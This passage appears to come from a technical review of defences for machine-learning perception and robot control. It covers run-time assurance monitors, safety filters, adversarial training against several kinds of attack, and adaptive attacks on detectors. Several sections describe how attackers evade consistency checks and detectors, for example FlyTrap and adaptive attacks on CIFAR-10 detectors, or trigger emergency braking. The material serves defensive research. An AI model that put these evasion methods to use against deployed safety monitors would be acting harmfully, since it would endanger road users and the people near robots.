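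The main attraction of run-time assurance is that a monitor that checks commands works the same way whether a sticker, a laser, snow or a software bug misled the model, whereas hardening protects against the kinds of change that its designers chose. It also makes proving safety more manageable. In commercial aviation, any failure more likely than about once in a billion flight hours must not breach strict safety limits. Nobody can show anything close to that for a large image network, but a simple monitor and a simple backup are much easier to verify. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this verification gets no harder as the model grows, and engineers don't have to repeat it each time the developer retrains the model. They add that run-time assurance should increase confidence in a system, not justify using a model that nobody trusts at all.

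### A simple controller behind a capable one

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). A capable main controller, which may contain networks that nobody can verify, runs the machine most of the time. A backup controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the machine safe. A decision module monitors the machine's state and the main controller's commands, and switches to the backup when necessary. The safety guarantee depends on the decision module and the backup working correctly in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that an operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the protection.

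The decision module must switch to the backup controller while recovery is still possible. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not crashed yet but which no controller can stop in time. The module must therefore keep the car in states from which the backup can still stop it, a much smaller set than the states in which it has not yet crashed.

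For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the boundary of that smaller set is the stopping distance:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car travels 10 m in the half-second before the brakes engage. Braking at 6 m/s² then takes another 400 / 12, or 33.3 m, for a total of 43.3 m. The table shows what happens if the monitor acts later.

| Distance to the obstacle when the monitor acts | Speed at impact |
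|---|---|
| 43.3 m | None: the car just stops |
| 40 m | 23 km/h |
| 30 m | 46 km/h |
| 20 m | 60 km/h |
| 10 m | 72 km/h |

A monitor works in steps, so it has to look one step ahead. One version that Hobbs and colleagues set out does this by simulating the backup:

1. Take the machine's current state and the command that the capable controller proposes.
2. Predict the state after one step of that command.
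3. Simulate the backup controller from there until the machine reaches a state it can safely stay in, such as standing still.
4. If the simulated path breaks no safety limit, let the command through. Otherwise, use the backup now.

Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second and the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 46 m from the obstacle. If the model outputs a command to hold speed, the car will be 44 m away after one step. This is more than the 43.3 m it needs to stop, so the monitor allows the command. If the model outputs a command to accelerate at 2 m/s², the car will be 43.99 m away at 20.2 m/s and will need 44.1 m to stop, so the monitor brakes instead. At 44 m, the monitor must also reject holding speed, because the next step would take the car to 42 m. The backup then stops the car with about 0.7 m to spare.

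The monitor approves a command only if the backup could still recover afterwards, so a safe recovery is always available at the next check. This proves the system safe, provided that the monitor calculates the distance, speed and road grip correctly. Other road users also move, so the car in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) computes all the positions that it and other vehicles could reach in the next moments, and switches to the backup if its positions touch those of another vehicle.

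An overly cautious monitor intervenes when it doesn't need to. On a wet road with 3 m/s² of braking, the same car needs 77 m to stop, so a monitor that always assumed a wet road would brake for obstacles that the model was about to handle correctly. For Auto GCAS, engineers in a 1995 study asked pilots to fly at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, they set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to pull up, and didn't count any later activation as a nuisance. The limit mattered because one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

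### Checking a model's output against the world

A braking monitor needs the positions of obstacles, which on most vehicles come from a model. Engineers therefore also check whether the model's outputs are physically plausible. Unlike an input detector, which examines the pixels, this check examines only the model's outputs.

Some checks are simple rules. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes one monitor that looks for objects that flicker in and out of successive frames, and another that turns the highway code into logical tests. *PerceMon* (2021) requires the box around each object to overlap its box in the previous frame by more than 30%. A system can also check signs against a map, which would contradict a motorway speed limit sign outside a school. For LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, *Temporal Consistency Checks to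 Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) predicts where objects should be from their earlier motion. It caught 91% of fake cars while running 41 times a second. That result does not cover attackers who keep up the deception over successive frames, which the paper left for later work.

Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, built one of the best-tested checks, PercepGuard. It exploits the fact that an object has to move like its class as well as look like it. A pedestrian's box is tall, narrow and usually near the edge of the frame, while a car's is wide and moves faster across an intersection. The check works as follows:

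1. The vehicle's ordinary software detects an object, names its class and tracks its box from frame to frame.
2. A small recurrent network, a type designed for sequences, receives only the series of boxes and predicts the class from their shape and motion.
3. If the two classes differ, the system raises an alarm.

On real driving footage, PercepGuard caught up to 99% of attacks with adversarial patches and wrongly flagged at most 5% of ordinary objects. Detection fell to 85.6% when attackers knew about the check and shaped the boxes to evade it. Man and colleagues then added the vehicle's own speed and its speed relative to the object, which raised detection to 99% in simulation. The extra data helps because a pedestrian can't keep pace with a car at 70 km/h, so an object that does must be mislabeled even if its box has the right shape for a pedestrian. In road tests with a screen or projector,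 the check caught 43 of 45 attacks.

PercepGuard's 5% false-alarm rate is too high for an automatic emergency response. A car that tracks 200 objects an hour would get about ten false alarms. PercepGuard also covers only misclassification, so it has nothing to check if an attack stops the car from detecting a pedestrian.

PercepGuard did less well when other researchers tested it in *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023). They built 147 sequences in which cars passed for pedestrians, and PercepGuard's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.781. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) developed an attack that draws a person-following drone dangerously close to its target. They designed it to look consistent over space and time, and report that it can get past the leading consistency checks. The attack misleads the drone about distance,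 whereas PercepGuard looks for misclassification. A later system by some of PercepGuard's developers, *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024), checks an object's label against estimates of its component parts. Attackers who knew about it needed perturbations 30 times stronger than in earlier attacks on object tracking.

A vehicle can also compare the outputs of two models that do different jobs with the same image. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test car approached a printed stop sign altered to hide it from the object detector. The detector missed the sign at 25 m and 20 m, but a second model, which outlines each object, still found it, and the mismatch raised an alarm. By the formula above, a car at 50 km/h needs 23 m to stop, so it could barely stop in time if the alarm came at 25 m, and would stop too late if it came at 20 m.

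### Safety filters for robots

Run-time assurance has become more important with vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and plain-language instructions into robot movements. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe VLAs as a way to connect knowledge from images and text to physical action. A robot that can follow almost any instruction has no short list of correct outputs to use in a formal proof, so developers often put a safety filter between the model and the motors.

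Simplex switches to another controller, whereas a safety filter usually changes the proposed movement as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number that is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary. The filter limits how fast this number may fall, and the limit tightens near the boundary. Suppose a robot arm must stay at least 20 cm from a person's hand, and the filter lets the remaining margin shrink by at most twice its size per second. At 30 cm the margin is 10 cm, so the arm may approach at up to 20 cm/s. If the model proposes 50 cm/s, the filter cuts it to 20 cm/s. At 25 cm the limit is 10 cm/s, and at 20 cm it is zero. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites filters of this type that make VLAs avoid collisions without changing the model.

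This rule needs a measured distance, and many hazards in a kitchen or workshop are hard to express as a distance. The monitor in *WAtcher* (2026) learns to judge danger from images instead. It is used with a world-action model, which is similar to a VLA but also predicts what the cameras will show after a movement. Before the robot makes a proposed movement, the monitor scores it using these predicted images. The monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe movements, was 95.7% on a benchmark of 300 questions and 85.3% on the robot's own proposals. Without the predicted images, its balanced accuracy on the robot's proposals was 80.2%.

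With 85.3% accuracy, the monitor still makes many mistakes. If it is equally accurate on safe and unsafe movements, and one proposal in 100 is unsafe, it will block about 17 safe movements for every unsafe one it stops. Better predictions would help only a little. Even when the monitor was given the true future from a simulator, its accuracy was only 89.9%, so much of the remaining error must come from how it judges the images.

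A monitor also needs to be fast. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that a collision can happen while the monitor is still diagnosing the problem. *WAtcher* needs 29 milliseconds per movement to predict the images. A larger prediction model raised accuracy on the robot's proposals to 87.2% but took 640 milliseconds. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 1.5 cm in 29 milliseconds and 32 cm in 640 milliseconds.

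Filters can also disrupt the model they protect. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) explains that when a filter corrects a robot's movement, the robot may end up in a situation the model wasn't trained on, where the model's next proposals are unreliable and the task fails. The paper addresses this by training the model on more varied demonstrations.

### A monitor that uses the fooled sensor

The most serious objection is that a monitor can repeat the model's mistake. If an attack hides a pedestrian from the camera software, and the braking monitor gets its list of obstacles from that software, the monitor will treat the road as clear even though its own calculations are correct. This arrangement is common. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a Simplex design in which both controllers receive the same sensor data, and in *How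 to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), the robot's model and safety filters use the same camera images.

Designers usually give the monitor its own source of information. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain, so nothing painted on the ground could fool it. A car's monitor can use radar to measure the distance to whatever is ahead without identifying it. A second sensor of the same kind adds much less protection. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, note that redundant sensors help against random attacks but not against an attacker who has studied that sensor. It is harder, though not impossible, to fool different kinds of sensor at once.

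Monitors also check their own data. Auto GCAS, for example, does not intervene when a system it depends on has failed. With a failed inertial navigation system, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. This rule makes sense for random faults, but it also lets an attacker switch the protection off by making the data look faulty.

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, offer a reply for machines that have only the one sensor. Their filter treats the image as possibly altered and acts safely for every situation it could represent:

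1. Take the camera image and consider all the images within the attack budget ε of it. If the attacker stayed within the budget, the true image is one of them.
2. Use bound propagation, the method that verifiers use for certificates, to find the range of positions that the network could report for those images. Widen the range by the network's known error.
3. Check whether the proposed command is safe from every position in the range.
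4. If it is not, choose the command with the best worst case.

In the braking example, suppose the camera estimates that the obstacle is 55 m away, but the altered image is consistent with any distance from 44 to 66 m. The filter uses 44 m and brakes almost at once, while a monitor that used the camera's estimate would brake 11 m later.

Rober and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated aircraft that taxied at 5 m/s, using a camera to stay within 10 m of the runway's centre line. Under attack, the aircraft left the runway without the filter but stayed on it with the filter. All 100,000 simulated paths consistent with what the camera showed also stayed on the runway when the filter was used. Each step took about 0.03 seconds.

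The guarantee holds only if the designers know the attack budget, which is the most an attacker can change each pixel. It does not cover a sticker, which can change pixels by more than that. The network's input images were only 8 by 16 pixels, and the preparatory calculation grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the machine. For a car with a full-size camera, the range of possible positions might be so wide that the filter would brake constantly. *GUARDIAN* shows that a monitor using the same fooled sensor as the network can still keep the system safe, but so far only for small systems and small changes to the image.

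### Machines that cannot stop

A car can usually brake to a halt as a convenient fallback, but an aircraft in flight cannot. Hobbs and colleagues argue that a fallback needs only a state, or a repeating pattern of states, in which the machine can safely remain. A fixed-wing aircraft can circle in clear airspace, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that keeps it away from its neighbours. Such patterns are safe only while the fuel lasts, so their purpose is to give a human or a slower system time to find a better solution.

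Good fallbacks for fast aircraft are hard to verify in advance because the best manoeuvre depends on where the other aircraft are. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) let an unverified controller propose the fallback, which the system then checks during flight. If a check fails, the aircraft can follow the last plan that passed. In their simulations, neural networks flew groups of F-16s, and the design provably prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

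Humanoid robots are a harder case because a robot that freezes mid-step can fall on somebody. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that all seven safety filters it tested on humanoids could fail. This was partly because a filter that checks only one step ahead can let the robot reach a position with no safe action left. The proof for Simplex avoids this gap because its monitor checks the whole recovery before approving a step, but simulating a full recovery is much harder for a walking robot than for a braking car.

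### Setting off the fallback on purpose

An attacker may try to make the model see a danger that isn't there, so that the safety system's response causes harm. Man and colleagues describe an attack in which a car mistakes the car in front for a person and stops on a highway. Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, cite a case in which tampering with sensor data made Apollo, an open-source driving system, brake in an emergency. That attacker had altered the vehicle's firmware, which requires far more access than putting up a sticker.

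An emergency stop mainly endangers the traffic behind. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² from 20 m/s stops in 33 m. A driver 20 m behind at the same speed, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then also brakes at 6 m/s², needs 63 m but has only 53 m, so the cars collide. If the first car brakes at 3 m/s² instead, it stops in 67 m, and the driver behind, still braking at 6 m/s², can stop in time. But a monitor that relies on this gentler braking must act 77 m before a real obstacle instead of 43 m, and the earlier it acts, the more often it will brake unnecessarily.

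Designers can reduce unnecessary hard braking by matching the vehicle's response to the strength of the evidence. If the camera system classifies an object as a pedestrian, but the object moves like a car and the radar shows it keeping its distance, the vehicle can increase the gap and carry on. It should brake hard only when an independent measurement confirms that something is in the way. This makes it harder for an attacker to trigger hard braking, but the vehicle will sometimes be slow to brake for a real pedestrian whom the second sensor has missed.

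Auto GCAS, which automatically steers aircraft away from the ground, is a useful precedent. Its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because an unnecessary manoeuvre can also kill. The system therefore does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt it. A driverless car has no driver to interrupt an unnecessary manoeuvre, so its designers have to work out in advance when stopping suddenly would be more dangerous than continuing.

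Even a harmless fallback lets an attacker interrupt the service. Waiting by the kerb is only a nuisance for a delivery robot, but an ambulance or a ventilator has to keep working. Tsai and colleagues therefore propose that an alarm transfer control to a verified backup that continues the same task, preferably with different sensors and software. On a small model car, their detectors recognised a blinded depth camera and tampered software quickly enough to start such a transfer.

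## Does hardening protect against attacks nobody trained for?

Hardening would be most valuable against new attacks, which nobody knows to look for. The case for it therefore depends on how well resistance to one kind of attack carries over to others.

Optimists expect hardening against one attack to help against others, because a model that resists one attack has stopped relying on some fragile patterns in the image that other attacks may also exploit. Pessimists reply that a model learns to resist only the changes it trained on, and can even become more vulnerable to others. Certificates cover unknown attacks only within a stated perturbation budget, so they don't resolve the disagreement.

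Defenders usually know something about the attacks they will face. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) call this partial knowledge, meaning that the defender can train on some of the attacks that will occur but not all. They consider it the most realistic assumption for image classifiers because attackers can reuse old methods as well as invent new ones. By contrast, a defender who prepares only for faint noise and then faces only stickers has no useful knowledge.

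### Counting failures under several attacks

An attacker who knows several methods can use whichever one works on a given image. The relevant measure is therefore union accuracy, the share of inputs a model classifies correctly under every attack in a set.

Suppose a model classifies ten images and gets eight right under one attack and seven under another. If the two images it misses under the first attack are among the three it misses under the second, it gets seven right under both. If the misses don't overlap, it gets only five right under both. Its union accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under both attacks, can therefore be anywhere from 50% to 70%, which is always below the 75% average of the two separate accuracies.

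Published robustness figures usually cover one kind of attack. Talluri tested ten RobustBench models against attacks that measure and limit the size of changes in different ways. The models' worst-case accuracy was on average 23.5 percentage points below their accuracy against L-infinity attacks. Models trained on L-infinity attacks were consistently weakest against L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes and so allow large changes to a few pixels.

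*MultiRobustBench* goes further and tests 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack, including warped images and shifted colours, at 20 strengths each. In the worst case, all 16 did worse than random guessing, though this is a harsh measure because it includes every attack at its greatest strength.

### Training on several kinds of attack at once

The obvious remedy is to train on more kinds of attack. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tried two ways of doing this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. For each image, one method trains on every kind of attack, and the other trains only on the attack that does the most damage.

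On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on L-infinity attacks had 71.0% robust accuracy against them, but its union accuracy, the share of images it classified correctly under both L-infinity and L1 attacks, was 16.4%. Training on the more damaging of the two attacks for each image raised union accuracy to 61.1%. That is about five points below the 66.2% that a network trained only on L1 attacks reached against those attacks. Training time also grows in proportion to the number of attack types.

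The same approach failed on handwritten digits with three kinds of attack (L-infinity, L1 and L2). Networks trained against a single kind resisted it well, but the network trained against all three had a union accuracy of only about 50%. It had learned to ignore any pixel below a certain brightness, which blocks faint changes but also leaves L1 and L2 attacks without a gradient to follow. The network therefore seemed to resist those attacks during training, but Tramèr and Boneh exposed the weakness with attacks that need no gradient.

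They also prove that for some data no model can resist two kinds of attack at once. The proof uses the earlier example of one strong feature, here +1 or −1, and 10,000 weak ones. A small L-infinity attack reverses the weak features but not the strong one, while an L1 attack of size 2 can reverse the strong feature and leave the weak ones unchanged. An input from one class under the first attack then looks just like an input from the other class under the second. Any label the model gives is wrong for one of them, so its average accuracy over the two attacks cannot exceed 50%, which it could also reach by always giving the same answer.

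Real images may not behave like this, but the CIFAR-10 results show a milder version of the conflict. Attackers can also combine methods. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on both L-infinity noise and small rotations. Its union accuracy, measured against an attacker who could choose either method for each image, was 65.7%. Accuracy fell to 56.0% when a single attack combined a weaker rotation with weaker noise, although the network had trained on both types of attack.

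Progress since then has been slow. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) divides the work among several expert networks and chooses between them for each image. Its union accuracy over L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks is 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only two to four points above the methods it was compared with. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) finds that gains against varied threats remain limited, whether developers add attacks, change the training objective, enlarge the model or combine several models.

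### Attacks kept out of training

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that measures how well models withstand attacks they weren't trained on. It uses six attacks that developers agree not to train on: L1 changes, warping, changes to the image's compressed JPEG form, and artificial fog, snow and striped noise. The attacker optimizes each one, for example by adjusting the brightness of individual snowflakes until the model fails. The score compares a model's accuracy under these attacks with that of the best models trained on them, and a score of 100 means the two are equal.

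Kang and colleagues trained 48 models on ImageNet-100. An ordinary network scored 14.0, and training on L2 attacks raised the score to 50.7, which is good evidence that resistance carries over to attacks not used in training. Adding L-infinity attacks to the training doubled the computation but raised the score only to 50.9.

Heavier training against one kind of attack could also make a model more vulnerable to others. Making the L-infinity training budget eight times larger raised the score against L-infinity attacks from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the score against unforeseen attacks from 42.3 to 31.8. A developer who ran only the usual L-infinity test would have missed the decline.

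In a 2023 revision of the same paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues switched to the full ImageNet and a new set of eight attacks, and reported plain accuracy. The table shows some of their results, with accuracy under the most damaging of the eight attacks in the last column. Union accuracy cannot be higher than this.

| Model | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under L-infinity 4/255 | Average over eight unforeseen attacks | Lowest of the eight |
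|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | L-infinity | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50 | L2 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ViT-base | L-infinity | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | None | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

The three ResNet-50 rows show the effect of hardening alone. It helps, but it lowers clean accuracy by at least 20 points and leaves the network almost defenceless against at least one of the eight attacks. DINOv2 has the highest average without any adversarial training, apparently because it is large and was trained on a very large collection of images.

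The two strongest models are weak against different attacks. The hardened ViT-base got 52.6% of images right under the JPEG attack but only 8.1% under one that overlays coloured polygons. DINOv2 got 14.3% right under the JPEG attack and 46.2% under the polygon one. The JPEG attack makes fine changes across the whole image, much like the attacks ViT-base was trained on, while the polygons look nothing like them. Hardening therefore seems to protect mainly against attacks similar to those used in training.

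Outside images, hardening against one attack may give no protection against others. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compared PGD with MalGuise, an attack that searches for a series of changes that will fool a malware detector. Training on MalGuise gave no protection against PGD, and training on PGD did not consistently help against MalGuise, even with a larger budget.

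Kaufmann and colleagues improved robustness on CIFAR-10 with less compute by combining adversarial training with PixMix, which blends training images with other pictures such as fractals. This raised average accuracy against unforeseen attacks from 41.4% to 47.4%, and accuracy on clean images from 84.3% to 87.1%.

### Training against changes that people cannot see

Another approach is to replace the usual budgets with one closer to human vision. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained models against any change too small for a person to notice. Nobody can calculate that set exactly, so they used a stand-in called LPIPS, which works as follows:

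1. Run the original and the altered image through a neural network.
2. Record the signals in each layer and rescale them so that no layer dominates.
3. Take the straight-line distance between the two sets of signals.

To check whether LPIPS distance matches human perception, the researchers briefly showed people pairs of images and asked whether the two were the same. The average LPIPS distance for each attack had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference. Adversarial training then proceeds as usual, except that the inner attack looks for the most damaging image within a set LPIPS distance.

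Laidlaw and colleagues tested their perceptually trained network on ImageNet-100 against five attacks that were not in its training: L-infinity, L2, JPEG, warping and recolouring. It classified 32.5% of images correctly under every attack (its union accuracy), compared with 12.3% for a network trained on L2 attacks and 0.5% for one trained on L-infinity attacks. Its accuracy on clean images was 72.6%, compared with 89.1% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the best perceptually trained network reached a union accuracy of 27.8%. A network trained directly on all four attacks in that test reached 21.4% and took four times as long to train, but its clean accuracy was much higher, at 84.0% against 71.6%.

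These results are the best support for the optimists among the tests on image classifiers, but Laidlaw and colleagues also built a stronger attack that searches the whole set of small LPIPS changes. It reduced the ImageNet-100 network to 2.4% accuracy, even though the network had trained to resist this kind of change. The 32.5% is therefore evidence of resistance to five particular methods, but weak evidence of resistance to all the changes that people would not notice.

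The advantage was also smaller on the newer benchmark. Kaufmann and colleagues found that perceptual training reached an average accuracy of 26.2% on a 100-class version, compared with 22.6% for the best L2 or L-infinity training. Adding a penalty on how much the network's internal features vary under attack raised the average to 29.5%.

### Patches and patterned clothing

Perceptual training leaves out stickers and printed clothing because people can see them. A vehicle is more likely to encounter these attacks, and the evidence that hardening works against them is more encouraging.

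Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, wanted an object detector to resist clothing whose pattern hides the wearer, without training on such clothing. Training on small patches alone did not achieve this, and doubling the patch size made the detector worse, possibly because large patches destroyed too much of the object. Their method combines two kinds of change in each training image:

1. Choose a random position for a patch inside the box around each object.
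2. Divide the patch into a grid and keep the half of the squares where the gradient is largest, since changes there do the most damage.
3. Alter those squares strongly, and add faint noise of at most 4/255 to the whole image.
4. Train the detector to find the objects anyway.

Training with the patches helps the detector cope with strong local changes, and the noise covers the rest of the image. The team measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100% that falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. The hardened detector scored 60.2% and 56.4% against two kinds of adversarial clothing designed with knowledge of the defence. The first score was 29.7 points higher than that of the best earlier defence. Training took about as much computation as ordinary training.

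The detector had not seen the clothing in training, but its designers chose the training changes with this kind of attack in mind. The result shows that well-chosen training can protect against a related attack, but does not show that it can protect against one nobody has imagined.

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) tested detectors on recorded videos of people wearing adversarial clothes. Adversarial training alone gave very high scores, and adding the paper's own defence stopped every attack. These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the clothes were designed to fool undefended detectors.

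### Updating the model as attacks appear

A defender who cannot cover every attack in advance can update the model whenever a new one appears. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, use a formal definition of success at this, called continual adaptive robustness. It has three parts:

- A tolerated loss on new attacks, δ_unknown, which applies just after the defender discovers one.
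- A lower tolerated loss on known attacks, δ_known, which applies the rest of the time.
- A grace period, Δt, for getting from the higher limit to the lower one.

At each moment, the loss is measured under the worst known attack for each input. Suppose the loss is the error rate, the limits are 70% and 40%, and the grace period is ten days. If the defender learns of an attack on 1 March, the model may fail on up to 70% of inputs until 11 March and on up to 40% after that.

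Time is measured from when the defender discovers the attack, not from when someone first uses it. A model can therefore meet the definition even if an attack unknown to its makers defeats it every time.

#### Forgetting old attacks

Dai and colleagues first train a network on the attacks known at the start, then fine-tune it (retrain it briefly) for each new one. Fine-tuning on the new attack alone quickly reduces resistance to the old ones. A CIFAR-10 network trained on L2 attacks had 69.7% accuracy against them, but only 45.45% after fine-tuning on a warping attack. Fine-tuning it again on L-infinity attacks cut its accuracy against warping from 54.5% to 11.17%.

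*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) found the same gradual forgetting. It proposes keeping a shared set of expert networks and, as new attacks appear, adding routers that decide how to combine the experts.

#### A bound on the gap between attacks

Dai and colleagues looked for a way to limit forgetting in the model's logits, the scores it calculates for each class before turning them into probabilities. They prove that, with high probability:

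gap in loss between two attacks ≤ M × (d₁ + d₂) + D

Here d₁ and d₂ are the furthest that the first and second attacks can move the logits from their clean values, averaged over a sample of images. M is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance, and D is an allowance for sampling error that shrinks as the sample grows. If neither attack can move the logits far from their clean values, both losses must be close to the clean loss and therefore to each other.

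Suppose an image has logits of 4 for the correct class and 1 for the other. The first attack moves them to 3 and 2, a distance of 1.41, and the second moves them to 2 and 3, a distance of 2.83. For the usual training loss M is 1.41, so ignoring sampling error, the losses can differ by at most 1.41 × (1.41 + 2.83), or 6.0. The actual losses are 0.31 and 1.31, a difference of 1.0. The bound is loose, so it is more useful as a guide to training than as a guarantee.

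It also cannot promise anything about an unforeseen attack, because nobody can measure how far that attack will move the logits. A developer can only reduce the distance for known attacks and hope that the other distance shrinks too. The method does this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = loss under attack + λ × furthest distance the attack moves the logits

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea resembles TRADES, but it measures straight-line distance between logits instead of comparing probabilities.

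#### What the penalty achieved

The main test on CIFAR-10 introduced four attacks one at a time: L2, warping, L-infinity and recolouring. The table compares union accuracy over all four attacks after the final step, and the training time for that step.

| Method | Union accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on the newest attack only | 2.49% | 3.11 hours |
| Fine-tune on a mixture of old and new attacks | 29.44% | 2.34 hours |
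| The same mixture, with the penalty throughout | 34.92% | 3.35 hours |
| Fine-tune on the worst attack for each image | 36.02% | 8.45 hours |
| Train from scratch on the worst attack for each image | 37.44% | 61.09 hours |

The penalty raised union accuracy by 5.48 points over the same mixture without it. Two other methods did slightly better but were slower. The penalty also reduced forgetting. After fine-tuning on warping alone, accuracy against L2 attacks fell by 7.62 points with the penalty, rather than 24.25 without it.

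Dai and colleagues then tried 144 pairs of first and second attacks, drawn from 12 kinds, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Using the penalty during fine-tuning raised union accuracy for most pairs, by as much as 8.66 points. A version that used random noise needed less computation and helped in initial training, but it often did harm during fine-tuning. The size of the benefit varied between data sets, and on CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset, training from scratch worked better than fine-tuning.

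The penalty had its largest effect before any update. A network trained only on L2 attacks had a union accuracy of 1.24% over four attacks, three of which it had never seen. Adding the penalty raised this to 31.27% and lowered clean accuracy by less than two points. But in a test of similar CIFAR-10 networks on all 12 kinds of attack, a weaker penalty raised union accuracy only from 0.10% to 5.94%. The best variant in that comparison reached 8.36%, which is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

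### When an update needs approval

An online service could install a new model within hours after training. For a vehicle or medical device whose updates need approval, the grace period also has to cover noticing the attack, collecting examples, testing the new model, getting approval and installing it on every unit. If these steps take 90 days, training from scratch instead of fine-tuning with the penalty adds about 58 hours, or less than 3%. The manufacturer might as well train from scratch and gain 2.5 points of union accuracy.

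This would change for a much larger model. If fine-tuning took two days, training from scratch would take more than five weeks at the same ratio.

Forgetting also makes approval harder. An update that fixes one weakness can reopen another, so test results from the previous version no longer count as evidence for the new one. The manufacturer has to repeat the tests for every earlier attack, and the number of tests grows with each update.

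A long grace period also makes the first limit, δ_unknown, more important than the speed of training. For three months, the device has only the resistance it got from its original training. The figures above range from about 31% union accuracy over four attacks to less than 9% over twelve, which is too low for either kind of product to rely on. Safety during those months depends on restricting how people use the device, or on monitors and fallbacks that don't need to recognise the attack.

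### What would settle the question

In a convincing test, developers would finalize their model before anyone designs the attacks. An independent team with full access to the model would then invent new kinds of attack, including physical ones. The developers would have a strong case that hardening protects against attacks the model wasn't trained on if its union accuracy came close to that of models trained on those same attacks, with little loss of clean accuracy. ImageNet-UA comes closest to this test, but its attacks are public, so developers can choose methods that happen to do well on them without training on them.

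Showing convincingly that hardening cannot protect against attacks nobody trained for would require a proof like Tramèr and Boneh's that applies to realistic images. Such a proof seems unlikely for changes that leave an object recognisable to people. Kaufmann and colleagues checked with human volunteers that their attacks, at the strength used in the benchmark, preserved what the images showed. The open problem is therefore how to train a model to use the information that remains.

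## Which defences survive an attacker who adapts?

Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks are limited because their designers chose the kinds of attack without regard to any particular defence. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and designs an attack to defeat it. Most defences that looked strong against fixed attacks have failed against adaptive ones.

### Why fixed attacks mislead

Each attack method leaves its own traces, and a defence can pass a test by recognizing them. PGD raises the model's confidence in a wrong answer as far as the limit on perturbation size allows, so that confidence is unusually high. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error, so its images lie unusually close to the boundary between two classes, where a little random noise flips the answer. A detector that checks for both signs will catch most images from either attack. But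 an attacker can produce an image that the model misclassifies with ordinary confidence and that lies at an ordinary distance from the boundary.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) adapted an attack to a detector whose developers claimed it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. They altered each image until the model's scores for the ten classes matched its scores for an ordinary image from a different class. The detector caught at most 17% of these images. When the attack also accounted for the noise that the detector adds to its inputs, the detector caught none, though it still wrongly flagged some ordinary images.

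A quirk in the data can mislead testers too. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined a detector that found rare pixel patterns in altered handwritten digits. The patterns came from the border of the images, which is almost always black in that data set and where the attacks had left faint marks. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and on them the detector found no difference between clean and altered images. Even on the digits, an attacker could evade the detector by leaving the border unchanged.

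### How an adaptive evaluation proceeds

The method that Tramèr and colleagues followed comes down to four steps:

1. Find what the defence relies on. Testers read the code and run its parts separately. One defence combined three networks and four scores, but only one of the scores made much difference to the answer.
2. Write an objective, the quantity that the attack will maximize, that includes this part. Against a detector, the objective must reward images that both fool the model and pass as ordinary.
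3. Optimize the objective thoroughly, with enough steps, several random starting points and, if progress stalls, a second method that works differently.
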